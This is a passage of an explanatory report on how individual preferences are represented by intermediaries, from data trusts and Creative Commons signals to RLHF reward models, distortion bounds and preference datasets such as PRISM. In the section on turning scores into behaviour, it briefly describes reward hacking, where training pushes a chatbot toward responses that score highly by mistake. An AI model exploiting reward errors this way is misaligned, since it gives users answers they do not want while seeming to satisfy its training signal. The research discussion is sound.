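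Together, the two papers make it hard to defend intermediaries in general, because an intermediary can correct the market's failure or take all the profit from it, depending on whom it works for. This supports Delacroix and Lawrence's insistence on loyalty and suggests that the EU's neutrality requirement may be too weak. However, both papers are theoretical, and neither tests a real data trust. The argument also applies less to photographs than to health records, since a picture of a harbour reveals very little about other photographers.

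### Who would join, and could they leave?

Delacroix and Lawrence expected few people to join a data trust. The risks are hard to understand, and many people don't know how much data companies gather about them. Trusts might therefore give more bargaining power only to people who already know how to look after themselves. One remedy would be to make large companies tell their users about trusts. Another would be to put people who make no choice in a publicly funded default trust and remind them often that they can switch. Some employers already enrol workers in a pension by default.

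The paper warns that this is paternalistic and needs regular review. As with Shoptet's default refusals, the size of the default trust would be weak evidence of how many people agreed with its policy. Unlike Shoptet, though, its trustees would have a duty to find out.

Members of the same trust can also have conflicting interests. A patient with a rare disease may want researchers to use as much data as possible, while another fears that her insurer will get hold of it. Trustees can't be fully loyal to both if they have one dataset to release or withhold. The law usually requires them to treat members impartially and follow the terms of the trust. Clear terms also help people avoid trusts that don't suit them. But nobody drafting the terms can foresee every use, as GEMA's mandate from before ChatGPT showed.

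The trustees then face all the difficulties of turning many preferences into one policy. A trust can reduce these difficulties by offering separate funds, such as one for academic research and another for commercial AI, and letting members choose. But each fund needs enough members to be useful, and every additional choice makes members less likely to respond, as with long forms that people don't fill in.

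Leaving can also cause problems. Household devices often record several people at once, so it may be impossible to separate the data of a member who moves out or changes trusts. Delacroix and Lawrence say that each trust could set its own rules for such cases. In Prewitt's imagined future, people who change coalitions can lose access to some digital services.

### Viljoen's objection

Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar, raised a more basic problem in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that most reforms treat data as a matter between one person and one company, and either pay people for their data or give them more control over it. But companies collect data largely because it lets them sort people into groups and act on what each group has in common. Data therefore creates relations among the people it describes, including people who never dealt with the company. Viljoen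 concludes that individual choice can't settle which of these relations are fair, and that democratic institutions should.

On this view, a data trust enlarges the group that consents but still leaves out the rest of the population. Suppose a trust lets an insurer train a model on the health records of 10,000 members, who are paid well. The insurer then uses the model to raise prices for a million people who resemble them. The trustees may have done their job perfectly, because they owe loyalty to the members. That duty could even prevent them from turning down a good offer to protect outsiders.

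Delacroix and Lawrence have a partial answer. They mean trusts to work alongside regulation, and they accept that public-interest rules should limit what trustees can do. A law could, for example, oblige all trusts to share some kinds of health data. They also suggest a family trust for genetic data, which one person could set up to benefit her children or other relatives. The trustees would then have to consider people who had contributed no data.

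This works for a family but probably not for a million strangers. Viljoen's argument is convincing where the main harm comes from what a model infers about groups. Her approach would give the public a say over which inferences insurers or employers may use, which a trust can't do. But that doesn't make individual choice unimportant. A parliament has to reach one answer for everyone, and its members know even less than a trustee about what a particular photographer wants. People can reasonably want both a law against unfair uses of data and the right to keep their own work out of a training set.

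### What people have tried

Data trusts are hard to count because organisations use the name for very different things. ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people?* acknowledges occasional confusion over the terms. The Data Trusts Initiative's *DTI response to DGA consultation* (2021) describes a data trust as an organisation in which individuals pool their rights and trustees make decisions for them. The ODI's three pilots, in 2018 and 2019, dealt with the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich. They explored how organisations could share data with one another, so they provide little evidence about whether trustees represent individuals well.

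The Data Trusts Initiative later supported three pilots that were closer to Delacroix and Lawrence's idea. They concerned a Scottish study of children from birth, the residents of Brixham in Devon, and patients' records at their family doctors. None appears to have negotiated with an AI developer on behalf of a large membership, so the central claim that pooled rights give people more power remains untested.

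Creative Commons is the nonprofit behind the best-known open licences, which have covered tens of billions of works. The licences' conditions often don't apply to AI training, and many people take a licence as permission to train. In June 2025, Creative Commons introduced CC signals, a set of preferences that creators and the custodians of collections could express to AI developers, such as a request for credit or for a contribution to the shared pool of knowledge. The system relied on developers' goodwill.

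By December 2025, Creative Commons was working on a pilot with the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets on terms its founders consider ethical and fair. The pilot was meant to test some form of legal enforceability and show which signals were popular and which changed developers' behaviour. Nobody studying opt-outs has answered that last question well. Creative Commons published no results in its April and May 2026 updates.

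By then Creative Commons had changed course anyway. Its April 2026 *Update on CC Signals* reports consistent feedback from its community that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power", a criticism Creative Commons accepted. The feedback came from a consultation, which didn't measure what developers did, and people who answer such consultations tend to be unhappy with the current system. But it fits the complaints about monitoring at the 2024 workshop on AI crawling, and Creative Commons had little to gain from admitting that its first design wasn't enough.

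In May, Creative Commons published a new plan that treats credit as a requirement and supports narrow AI opt-outs that don't restrict research or preservation. It is also developing a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and research institutions set enforceable conditions for access to their open collections, with stricter conditions for companies that download in bulk. A library could then refuse a developer access to its oral histories and legally enforce that refusal, but the people who recorded their memories would still depend on the library to ask them what they wanted.

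## What happens to individual preferences inside a reward model?

People's preferences about how a chatbot should behave also pass through intermediaries. Developers record which AI responses people prefer and use this preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use RLHF.

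### From an annotator to a chatbot

Suppose the photographer takes a part-time job comparing chatbot answers. A user has asked whether to let AI companies train on his pictures. One answer advises him to refuse, and the other explains both sides without recommending anything. The photographer finds the first answer more helpful, but several other people's decisions affect what happens to her preference.

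The AI developer writes guidelines for the annotators who compare responses. If they must favour neutral answers on disputed questions, an annotator has to choose the neutral answer even when she prefers another. Her label then reflects the developer's preference, although the dataset records it as her own.

A data vendor recruited the photographer. The vendor affects whose preferences the developer collects by deciding where to advertise, which languages to require and how much to pay. The photographer is an intermediary too, because her label stands in for the judgments of users who will never see these two answers and didn't choose her to judge for them.

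The vendor or the developer may give the same pair of responses to three annotators and keep only the majority's answer. If one annotator disagrees with the other two, the final dataset doesn't include her view. The developer then decides how to combine the labels into a reward model and how strongly to train the chatbot on its scores.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this process treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a shared truth. That is reasonable for an arithmetic problem, where a dissenting annotator has probably made a mistake, but less so for advice about AI training, where two careful people can want different answers.

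### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher.

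The developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in A's favour. As An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting*, the majority's choice therefore gets the higher score when there is only a single pair.

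The formula suits one person who is slightly unsure. When a developer applies it to a group in which 40% of people firmly prefer B, it treats the group as one hesitant person who chooses B 40% of the time.

### Why the majority's favourite can lose

With three responses, the majority's favourite can come second. Suppose that 60 people rank A first, then B, then C, while 40 rank B first, then C, then A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. These scores predict the following:

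| Comparison | People who prefer the first response | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can match all the true percentages. The best fit instead matches each response's average win rate. A wins 60% of the time against each rival, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. C's average is 20%. A response's predicted average rises with its score, so B, which has the highest average, gets the highest score.

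Borda's rule gives the same order, with 140 points for B, 120 for A and 40 for C. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that RLHF ranks responses by Borda's rule when it pools people whose differences the data don't record. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

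B may or may not be the better choice. If everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0, B is worth 70 in total and A is worth 60. But if the 60 people who rank B second value it at only 0.05, B is worth 43, even though the comparisons are the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which Borda's rule serves people badly. A minority of students have low incomes and care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, US government grants for such students. Preference learning gives their wishes too little weight because a response's average win rate hardly rises further once someone prefers it to nearly every alternative, however much more that person would gain from it.

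The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. If the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from a pool, B scores highest only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Suppose the pool has three versions of A, two of B and one of C, and people are indifferent between versions of the same answer. A then scores highest, but adding a reworded copy of C puts B ahead.

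This is how Borda's rule breaks Arrow's third condition. This violation matters in practice because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Whoever selects the responses for comparison can therefore change which one scores highest, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

### When annotators settle disagreements first

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice from the annotators' answers before fitting the reward model. If everyone votes on each pair, this amounts to Copeland's rule, and A gets the highest score because it wins both its contests.

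Real panels are usually much smaller than 100 people. If three randomly drawn annotators settle each label, A beats each rival in about 65% of labels, for an average win rate of 0.65. B's average is 0.68, so B still comes first. With five annotators, A's average rises to 0.68 and B's falls to 0.66, which puts A first. The size of the panel therefore determines which answer the chatbot learns to prefer.

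A developer could also choose a different fitting formula. An and colleagues designed formulas that follow Copeland's rule or Kemeny's, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons, but tested them only on artificial data. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can end up using Borda's rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to settle disagreements.

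In these examples, every response can have its own score. A real reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it relies on features that many responses share. A very crude model might judge answers only by length. If annotators usually prefer longer answers, it will score a long wrong answer above a short correct one, even if everyone prefers the short one. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that reward models with a fixed set of features can contradict a unanimous preference in this way, even with complete data. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens.

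### From scores to behaviour

The developer finally trains the chatbot to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to:

original probability × e^(s × score)

The number s sets how strongly the developer pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original chatbot gives A, B and C equally often. With the fitted scores from the example and s set to 1, the trained chatbot gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With s set to 10, it gives B more than 95% of the time and A less than 5%, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

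Small differences in score can therefore become large differences in behaviour. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adds that the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. If the developer penalises large changes to the model, two sets of scores that rank the responses identically can still produce different chatbots.

Training also changes which responses the chatbot gives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can predict annotators' choices well on the responses they compared, but inaccurately score the new ones the trained chatbot produces. Training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. This problem, known as reward hacking, can occur even if every annotator wants the same thing.

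### How much can RLHF lose in the worst case?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of RLHF, which is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare RLHF delivers. In their model, each user values each response between 0 and 1. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with her values multiplied by β in place of the scores, so a higher β means that her choices follow her values more reliably, as in Alipour and Goyal's model of voting. The developer has unlimited comparisons, but each user may provide only one, and the trained chatbot must stay within a set distance of the original model.

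Some loss is unavoidable under these assumptions. Suppose β is 5 and 1,000 users compare A with many other responses. Of these users, 199 value A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 801 value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The 199 choose A 99% of the time and the 801 choose it 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other response. All the responses look equally good to the developer, although A is worth 199 in total and each of the others only about 80. A developer who picks one at random will probably miss A and deliver about 40% of the possible welfare.

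Comparisons exaggerate weak preferences in relation to strong ones. When β is 5, the probability curve is about 2.5 times as steep near a tie as it is on average between a tie and the strongest possible preference. Gölz and colleagues proved that, when each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.5 for β = 5 and approaches β/2 as β grows. A larger β makes people's choices more consistent but also hides how strongly they feel, since a slight preference then produces nearly the same choices as a strong one.

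Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a chatbot that no other permitted chatbot would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it doesn't fit scores to do this. RLHF can do much worse, and a second example shows why.

Suppose β is still 5 and there are three responses, X, Y and Z. Of 1,000 users, 25 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The other 975 value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0. Summed over all users, X is worth 195 and Y is worth 25. But Y beats Z in 3.1% of comparisons, while X beats Z in 3.0%, because Y's few supporters prefer it so strongly. If Z makes up 99.5% of the responses that annotators see, comparisons with Z mostly determine the fitted scores, and Y gets a higher score than X.

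That error is harmless if the chatbot can answer Z. But suppose the original model gives X and Y about equally often and almost never gives Z, and the developer allows only a limited change from that model. Training then moves the chatbot to Y, and users get only about an eighth of the welfare X would have given them. In a similar example where β is 10, they get less than 1/600 of the welfare they could have had. Nash learning avoids the error because it compares only the chatbots the developer would permit. X beats Y in 71% of comparisons, so Nash learning chooses X.

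Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in cases like this one, and that it has no limit if the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other. They also applied part of their analysis to Chatbot Arena and found that the top model could be much less useful on average than one below it. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes. But these are also worst cases, and they don't show that the leaderboard is wrong.

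### The reply

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argued in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch in the data and isn't inherent to RLHF. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so this one is more a refinement of the earlier work than an attack on it.

In the example with X, Y and Z, annotators almost always see Z, but the original model almost never produces it. Oko and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch with B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. If annotators see a response 1,000 times as often as the model produces it, B is at least 6.9. Assuming the developer clips the scores (cuts off extreme values) before training, the researchers find that the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to β × B. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to β, like the distortion from Nash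 learning, though it may still be several times as large.

| Method and conditions | Worst-case distortion when β is large |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 |
| RLHF, free to choose any response | Between about β and β²/4 |
| RLHF, limited change, any comparison data | Can grow exponentially with β |
| RLHF, limited change, clipped scores, comparisons drawn from the original model | Proportional to β |

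The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allow any mix of comparisons, don't clip the scores, and explicitly leave open what happens when annotators compare responses drawn from the original model. Oko and colleagues answer that question for clipped scores. Brodkey and colleagues note that this result also assumes unlimited comparisons and that the developer draws both responses in each pair independently.

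The source of a real project's comparisons therefore partly determines which paper describes it better. A developer who asks annotators to compare new responses from the model it is about to train is close to the favourable case. A developer who saves money on annotation by reusing comparisons of another model's answers, or by buying an existing dataset, may not be, and a different guarantee may then apply.

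The paper's lay summary says that in the favourable case RLHF can be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", but the theorem guarantees less. A distortion proportional to β still allows a large loss when people's choices follow their values closely. The guarantee also applies to the average user, so it doesn't protect a minority.

### Majorities that go round in circles

A single score also can't represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose three equal-sized groups of annotators rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Scores that match the first two majorities must place A above B and B above C, so they also place A above C, which contradicts the third majority.

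Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same percentages to show the limits of giving each answer a single score. To match each majority, the reward model would need a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69 points, between the two answers' scores. But the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero, and here they would add up to 2.08. The model fits best by giving all three answers the same score, so it predicts a tie in every comparison even though each has a clear winner.

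A more sophisticated reward model can make this problem more visible instead of solving it. A crude model that couldn't distinguish A from C would treat them as one answer, which would beat B in half of its comparisons, so the circle would disappear from the data as the model represents them. The model would fit these simplified data perfectly, but only because it didn't represent the difference between A and C.

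Dong and colleagues proved that this tension is general. Under a mild assumption, as the reward model takes in more detail, the minimum error from failing to distinguish responses never rises and the minimum error from inconsistent majorities never falls. They also tested the theory on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot answers, and found that the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail. This is evidence that the tension exists in real preferences, but it doesn't show how often the majority preferences of chatbot users form circles.

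Nash learning can represent a circle without forcing the answers into an order. In the example, it would train the chatbot to give A, B and C a third of the time each. This reflects the disagreement better than a tie-break that always favours A. But each user still gets one answer at a time, and whichever answer the chatbot gives, two thirds of users would have preferred another.

### What pooling does to real subgroups

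Average welfare can rise while some people become worse off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each person's gain or loss compared with choosing between responses at random. In the paper's model, if two people want exactly opposite things equally strongly, one loses whatever the other gains from training.

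In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings from 3,369 people to generate one comparison per person. They trained a single policy on the pooled comparisons. They then used ratings from people outside the training data to check how well the policy served different groups, including those defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

The pooled policy raised average welfare above what people would get from a random coffee, but lowered it for several of the groups. Although the policy learned from people's preferences, it left its worst-served group further from its best option than random serving did. The best fixed choice was worth 1.28 times what that group received, compared with 1.12 times under random serving.

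The researchers deliberately included some groups with unusual tastes, so the result doesn't show what happens to a typical group. The policy also came from a form of Nash learning, not a fitted reward model. The 1.28 therefore measures the loss from serving everyone from pooled comparisons, and the additional effect of Borda's rule could increase or reduce that loss.

Even so, the measured loss is far below the theoretical extremes. In the main test, comparisons followed people's ratings exactly, which corresponds to an infinite β, so the theory sets no limit on the loss. When the researchers added noise by setting β to 4, the loss for the worst-served group was 1.27. The theoretical limit for Nash learning at that noise level is about 2.07, and it applies only to the population average.

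Pooling did better in a companion test with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The figure for the worst-served group was 1.36 with the pooled policy and 1.74 with random answers. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, and almost no one rated them highest, so learning to avoid them helped every kind of user. But the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the ratings by playing sixteen personas, so they are weak evidence of how much real users would disagree.

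## How can preference data be collected so that individual wishes survive?

A developer can only respect wishes that somebody has recorded. If a photographer compares chatbot answers and the only record is one anonymous label, nobody can later work out how strongly she felt or why. What a chatbot can learn about her therefore depends on what the collectors decide to record before training starts.

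### Whom to ask

HH, an older Anthropic dataset, contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Each person made almost 1,500 comparisons on average, so one person's quirks can have a real effect on the reward model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a larger group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023 and rated the answers.

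Kirk and colleagues then tested how much it matters who chooses the model. They let small groups from their American and British samples pick one model for everyone, and measured how well it suited the rest. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that people liked less on average. All-male groups tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the American sample, a panel of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of 100 did. A collector who checked only average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-white panel, even though it appeared to choose worse for people who weren't white.

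Most researchers hire a company to find participants, and the company's pool has gaps. PRISM's participants came from Prolific, a crowdwork platform whose workers outside Britain and the United States are concentrated in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies to keep a few countries from dominating, but the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports a public consultation run with Anthropic. The researchers couldn't match their American sample to the population by race because they depended on a survey company's demographic tools. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it.

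People who avoid AI are probably missing from both studies. About 84% of PRISM's participants had already used a language model. Surveys of websites have a similar problem, because sites that block Common Crawl are missing from lists drawn from its archive.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, covers fewer countries but has more data on each. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Such breadth is expensive. Meta's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, while PRISM's earned £9.

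Even a large sample gives little information about small groups. A community that makes up 2% of the population will have about 20 members in a sample of 1,000. If 15 of them prefer an answer, the share of the whole community that prefers it could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The collector could recruit 200 members instead, and give each a tenth of the usual weight when calculating the overall average. This would cut the uncertainty about the community to roughly a third, but the collector has to know in advance which groups to look for.

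### What to ask

Annotators can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose a user tells a chatbot he is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the data won't show the preference for a religious one, however many religious people the collector recruits.

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. With the polling company YouGov, they asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among four answers to each of several everyday questions. Two of the answers represented opposing values, and a third represented a balance between them. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 language models tested gave much more similar answers, which leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. The models' English answers matched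 only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four candidate answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained one that reflected traditional values.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They also used PRISM's questions to train models towards particular values. The fine-tuned models did hardly better than the originals when trained with ordinary candidate answers, even ones from 21 different models, but won about 70% to 90% of comparisons when trained with the more varied candidates. A language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the candidates matter, but not that real users would be happier. Newer models may also produce more varied answers without the special instruction.

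A varied set of answers can still leave out what someone wants, so people also need a way to reject all of them. Community Alignment asks people to pick a favourite out of four answers, which doesn't record how much they liked it. PRISM's scale runs from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so a participant can give every answer a low score. In the study behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each question and could also mark answers as unacceptable. One participant rejected all four answers to a question about eating beef, apparently because they pressured people to give up food they love. The ranking alone would have shown which answer this person preferred, but not that they found all four unacceptable.

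PRISM's scale also records how strong a preference is, since scores of 90 and 10 show a much stronger preference than 90 and 85. But scoring takes more thought than choosing, so the scores are noisier, and two people who like a response equally may score it differently. A collector can stretch everyone's scores to the same range. This removes some of the difference in how people use the scale, but it also makes someone who hardly cares appear to care deeply.

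It helps to collect people's reasons along with their choices, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. The photographer may prefer an answer that advises refusing AI training because she agrees with the advice, or because the answer is shorter. A reward model could learn to favor either the advice or the brevity from her label. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) drew on OpenAI's study to make such reasons usable. Participants scored criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could add their own criteria.

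The general principles people state are only a weak guide to their particular choices. PRISM's participants first said which qualities they valued in a chatbot, and later explained their ratings of actual answers. The qualities they named at the start were only weakly related to the reasons they gave later. The models or the task design may be partly responsible, but a collector who asks only about principles could misjudge how people will rate real answers.

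### What to keep

The three newer datasets keep far more about each person than a bare label:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | About 1,000 |
| Countries | 75 (birth) | 5 | 19 (residence) |
| Form of answer | Score from 1 to 100 | Favourite of four | Ranking, plus scored criteria |
| Reasons | After each conversation | For 44% of comparisons | For each ranking |
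| People per question | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 questions | About 17 on average |

All three identify annotators by a code, so a developer can see which labels came from the same person. Only the last two regularly show how different people judged the same answers. With ten annotators on a question, a developer can tell a six-to-four split from unanimity, but those ten people could have covered ten questions instead.

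Hitzig and colleagues published their criteria in two versions, which show how individual wishes can be lost when a collector removes disagreement. The full version contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions, including ones that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should include Islamic context. The shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per question and omits the one about Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

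In a follow-up test, the two versions ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time and agreed equally well with the crowd's overall ranking. Pruning therefore makes little difference if the aim is to predict the crowd's ranking. But the people whose criteria were removed lose out, and agreement with the crowd can't measure that loss.

The full version also involves choices, such as how to weight each criterion. The weight is the criterion's average score multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who scored it, so one person's +10 counts as much as an average of +5 from 16 people. Because participants didn't see the criteria that others had written, a developer can't tell whether a lone +10 expresses an unusual wish or one that many people share.

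A useful record would also show whom each annotator was speaking for. OpenAI's participants ranked the answers twice, once for themselves and once for the world. On the beef question, one participant's personal favourite was an answer defending beef as part of people's heritage, but they ranked it last for the world. A dataset that mixed the two rankings would misrepresent this person. It would also help to record who recruited each annotator, what guidelines they followed, and whether a label is their own or the result of a vote.

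The more data a collector keeps about people, the easier it becomes to identify them. PRISM links conversations on subjects such as abortion to details like age, religion and country of birth. If profiles use six age bands, three genders, ten religions and 75 countries, there are 13,500 possible combinations for 1,500 people, so many participants could be the only person with their combination. Kirk and colleagues checked the data for personal information and forbid users of the dataset to identify anyone, but accept that risks remain.

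Publishing broader categories and restricting access to full profiles would reduce those risks. Deleting the codes would go too far, because nobody could then remove the labels of someone who withdrew, or tell whether 100 labels came from 100 people or from one.

### How to combine the answers

A developer can give different groups different answers, but most people belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, and most would have too little data for a separate policy. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one policy for each group and mix the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. Each new comparison from a user updates all of that user's groups.

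Given enough data, the method guarantees that no other way of answering would be much more popular within any group than the one it produces. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, each group's distortion also stays within the limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. The distortion approaches 1, the ideal, in a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer that the developer permits.

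The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups because the error falls with the square root of the number of group members who have answered. A group with 1% of the users has about ten times the error of the whole population. For a question with 20 possible answers, the developer needs about a tenth as many comparisons to get the same guarantee if it asks about answers the chatbot is likely to give instead of random pairs. But the theory covers a single question with a fixed list of answers, and the guarantee applies only to groups that the developer named in advance.

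These methods assume that people answer honestly. Suppose Ana cares only about brevity in a chatbot and Ben only about warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, and another scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The first is worth 0.5 to each of them, or 1 in total. The second is worth 0.75 to Ana and nothing to Ben. A system that maximises total value chooses the first. But if Ana labels answers as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, the first answer appears to be worth nothing to her. The apparent totals are then 0.5 and 0.75, so the system chooses the second answer, which she prefers.

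*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods can reward annotators for dishonest labels. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can ruin the result for everyone. But a method that never rewards dishonesty must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, so with ten annotators it may deliver only a tenth of the possible welfare.

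The compromise fits a separate reward model to each annotator and takes the median of each weight. If Ana's weight on warmth is 0 and two other annotators' weights are both 1, the median is 1. Ana can report −1 or −100 instead of 0 without changing the median, whereas an average would fall. The method also allows for estimation errors by choosing the chatbot that does best under the least favourable plausible weights. The more comparisons an annotator labels, the less she can gain by lying. The chatbot approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

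This result assumes that people's values are weighted sums of known features, that the chatbot can vary each feature independently, and that each person's comparisons cover the range of possible behaviour. It also assumes that the middle weight is close to the average, which is not true when a few people care intensely, because the rule ignores sincere strong preferences as well as exaggerated ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a separate vote on each decision the chatbot will face removes the incentive to exaggerate for the same reason, since it counts only which option each person prefers.

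Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe rules that maximise average welfare while limiting how much any person or group can lose. A developer could use such a rule to protect a minority without giving it a veto. But the developer would need good estimates of everyone's preferences to know how much each person or group would lose.

A person's wishes are safest when they aren't combined with other people's. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer, so many people would be better off with their own model or settings. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for an AI in their own words, and a chatbot could follow each user's. Training a model for one person takes much more data than following instructions does. The typical annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, and even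 67 is very little for learning someone's tastes on every subject.

Personal settings depend on people changing them, and those who don't will share a default. Such settings are also unsuitable when one user's choice affects others. A user who wants help with targeted political manipulation shouldn't get it just by changing a setting, so the developer needs a rule that applies to everyone.

### Asking people to write the rules

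Huang and colleagues tried to make such rules collectively by asking 1,002 American adults for principles that an AI chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online consultation tool, to vote on one another's statements, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on the results using Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a model to follow written principles.

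The software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. Each statement's score was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B:

score = P(agree in A) × P(agree in B)

The cut-off was about 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72 and just missed it. One with 99% and 50% would score about 0.5 and fail, even if the first group were far larger. The cut-off protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but it also removes principles that matter a great deal to one group and leave the other indifferent.

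The organisers made several other choices that limited which of the public's views were passed on. Moderators reduced the statements to 275, excluding "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of doing so. The organisers set the cut-off to keep as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained. The trained model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well on language and maths. Nobody could directly measure how closely its behaviour followed the public's principles.

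Written principles also postpone some disagreements. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to resolve conflicts between principles that apply to the same answer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing principles on people's reasons and values, which could at least show the reasons for a conflict. *What are human values* (2024) describes a similar trial in which 500 Americans considered what a chatbot should value in divisive situations, such as giving advice about abortion. About 89% felt well represented by the process. This is encouraging, but people can feel well represented by a fair process even if the chatbot later behaves in ways they dislike.

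OpenAI's study gave participants less say over the rules. The company wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model applied the Spec to the same answers participants had ranked, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the model was also trained on human preferences, so part of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec.

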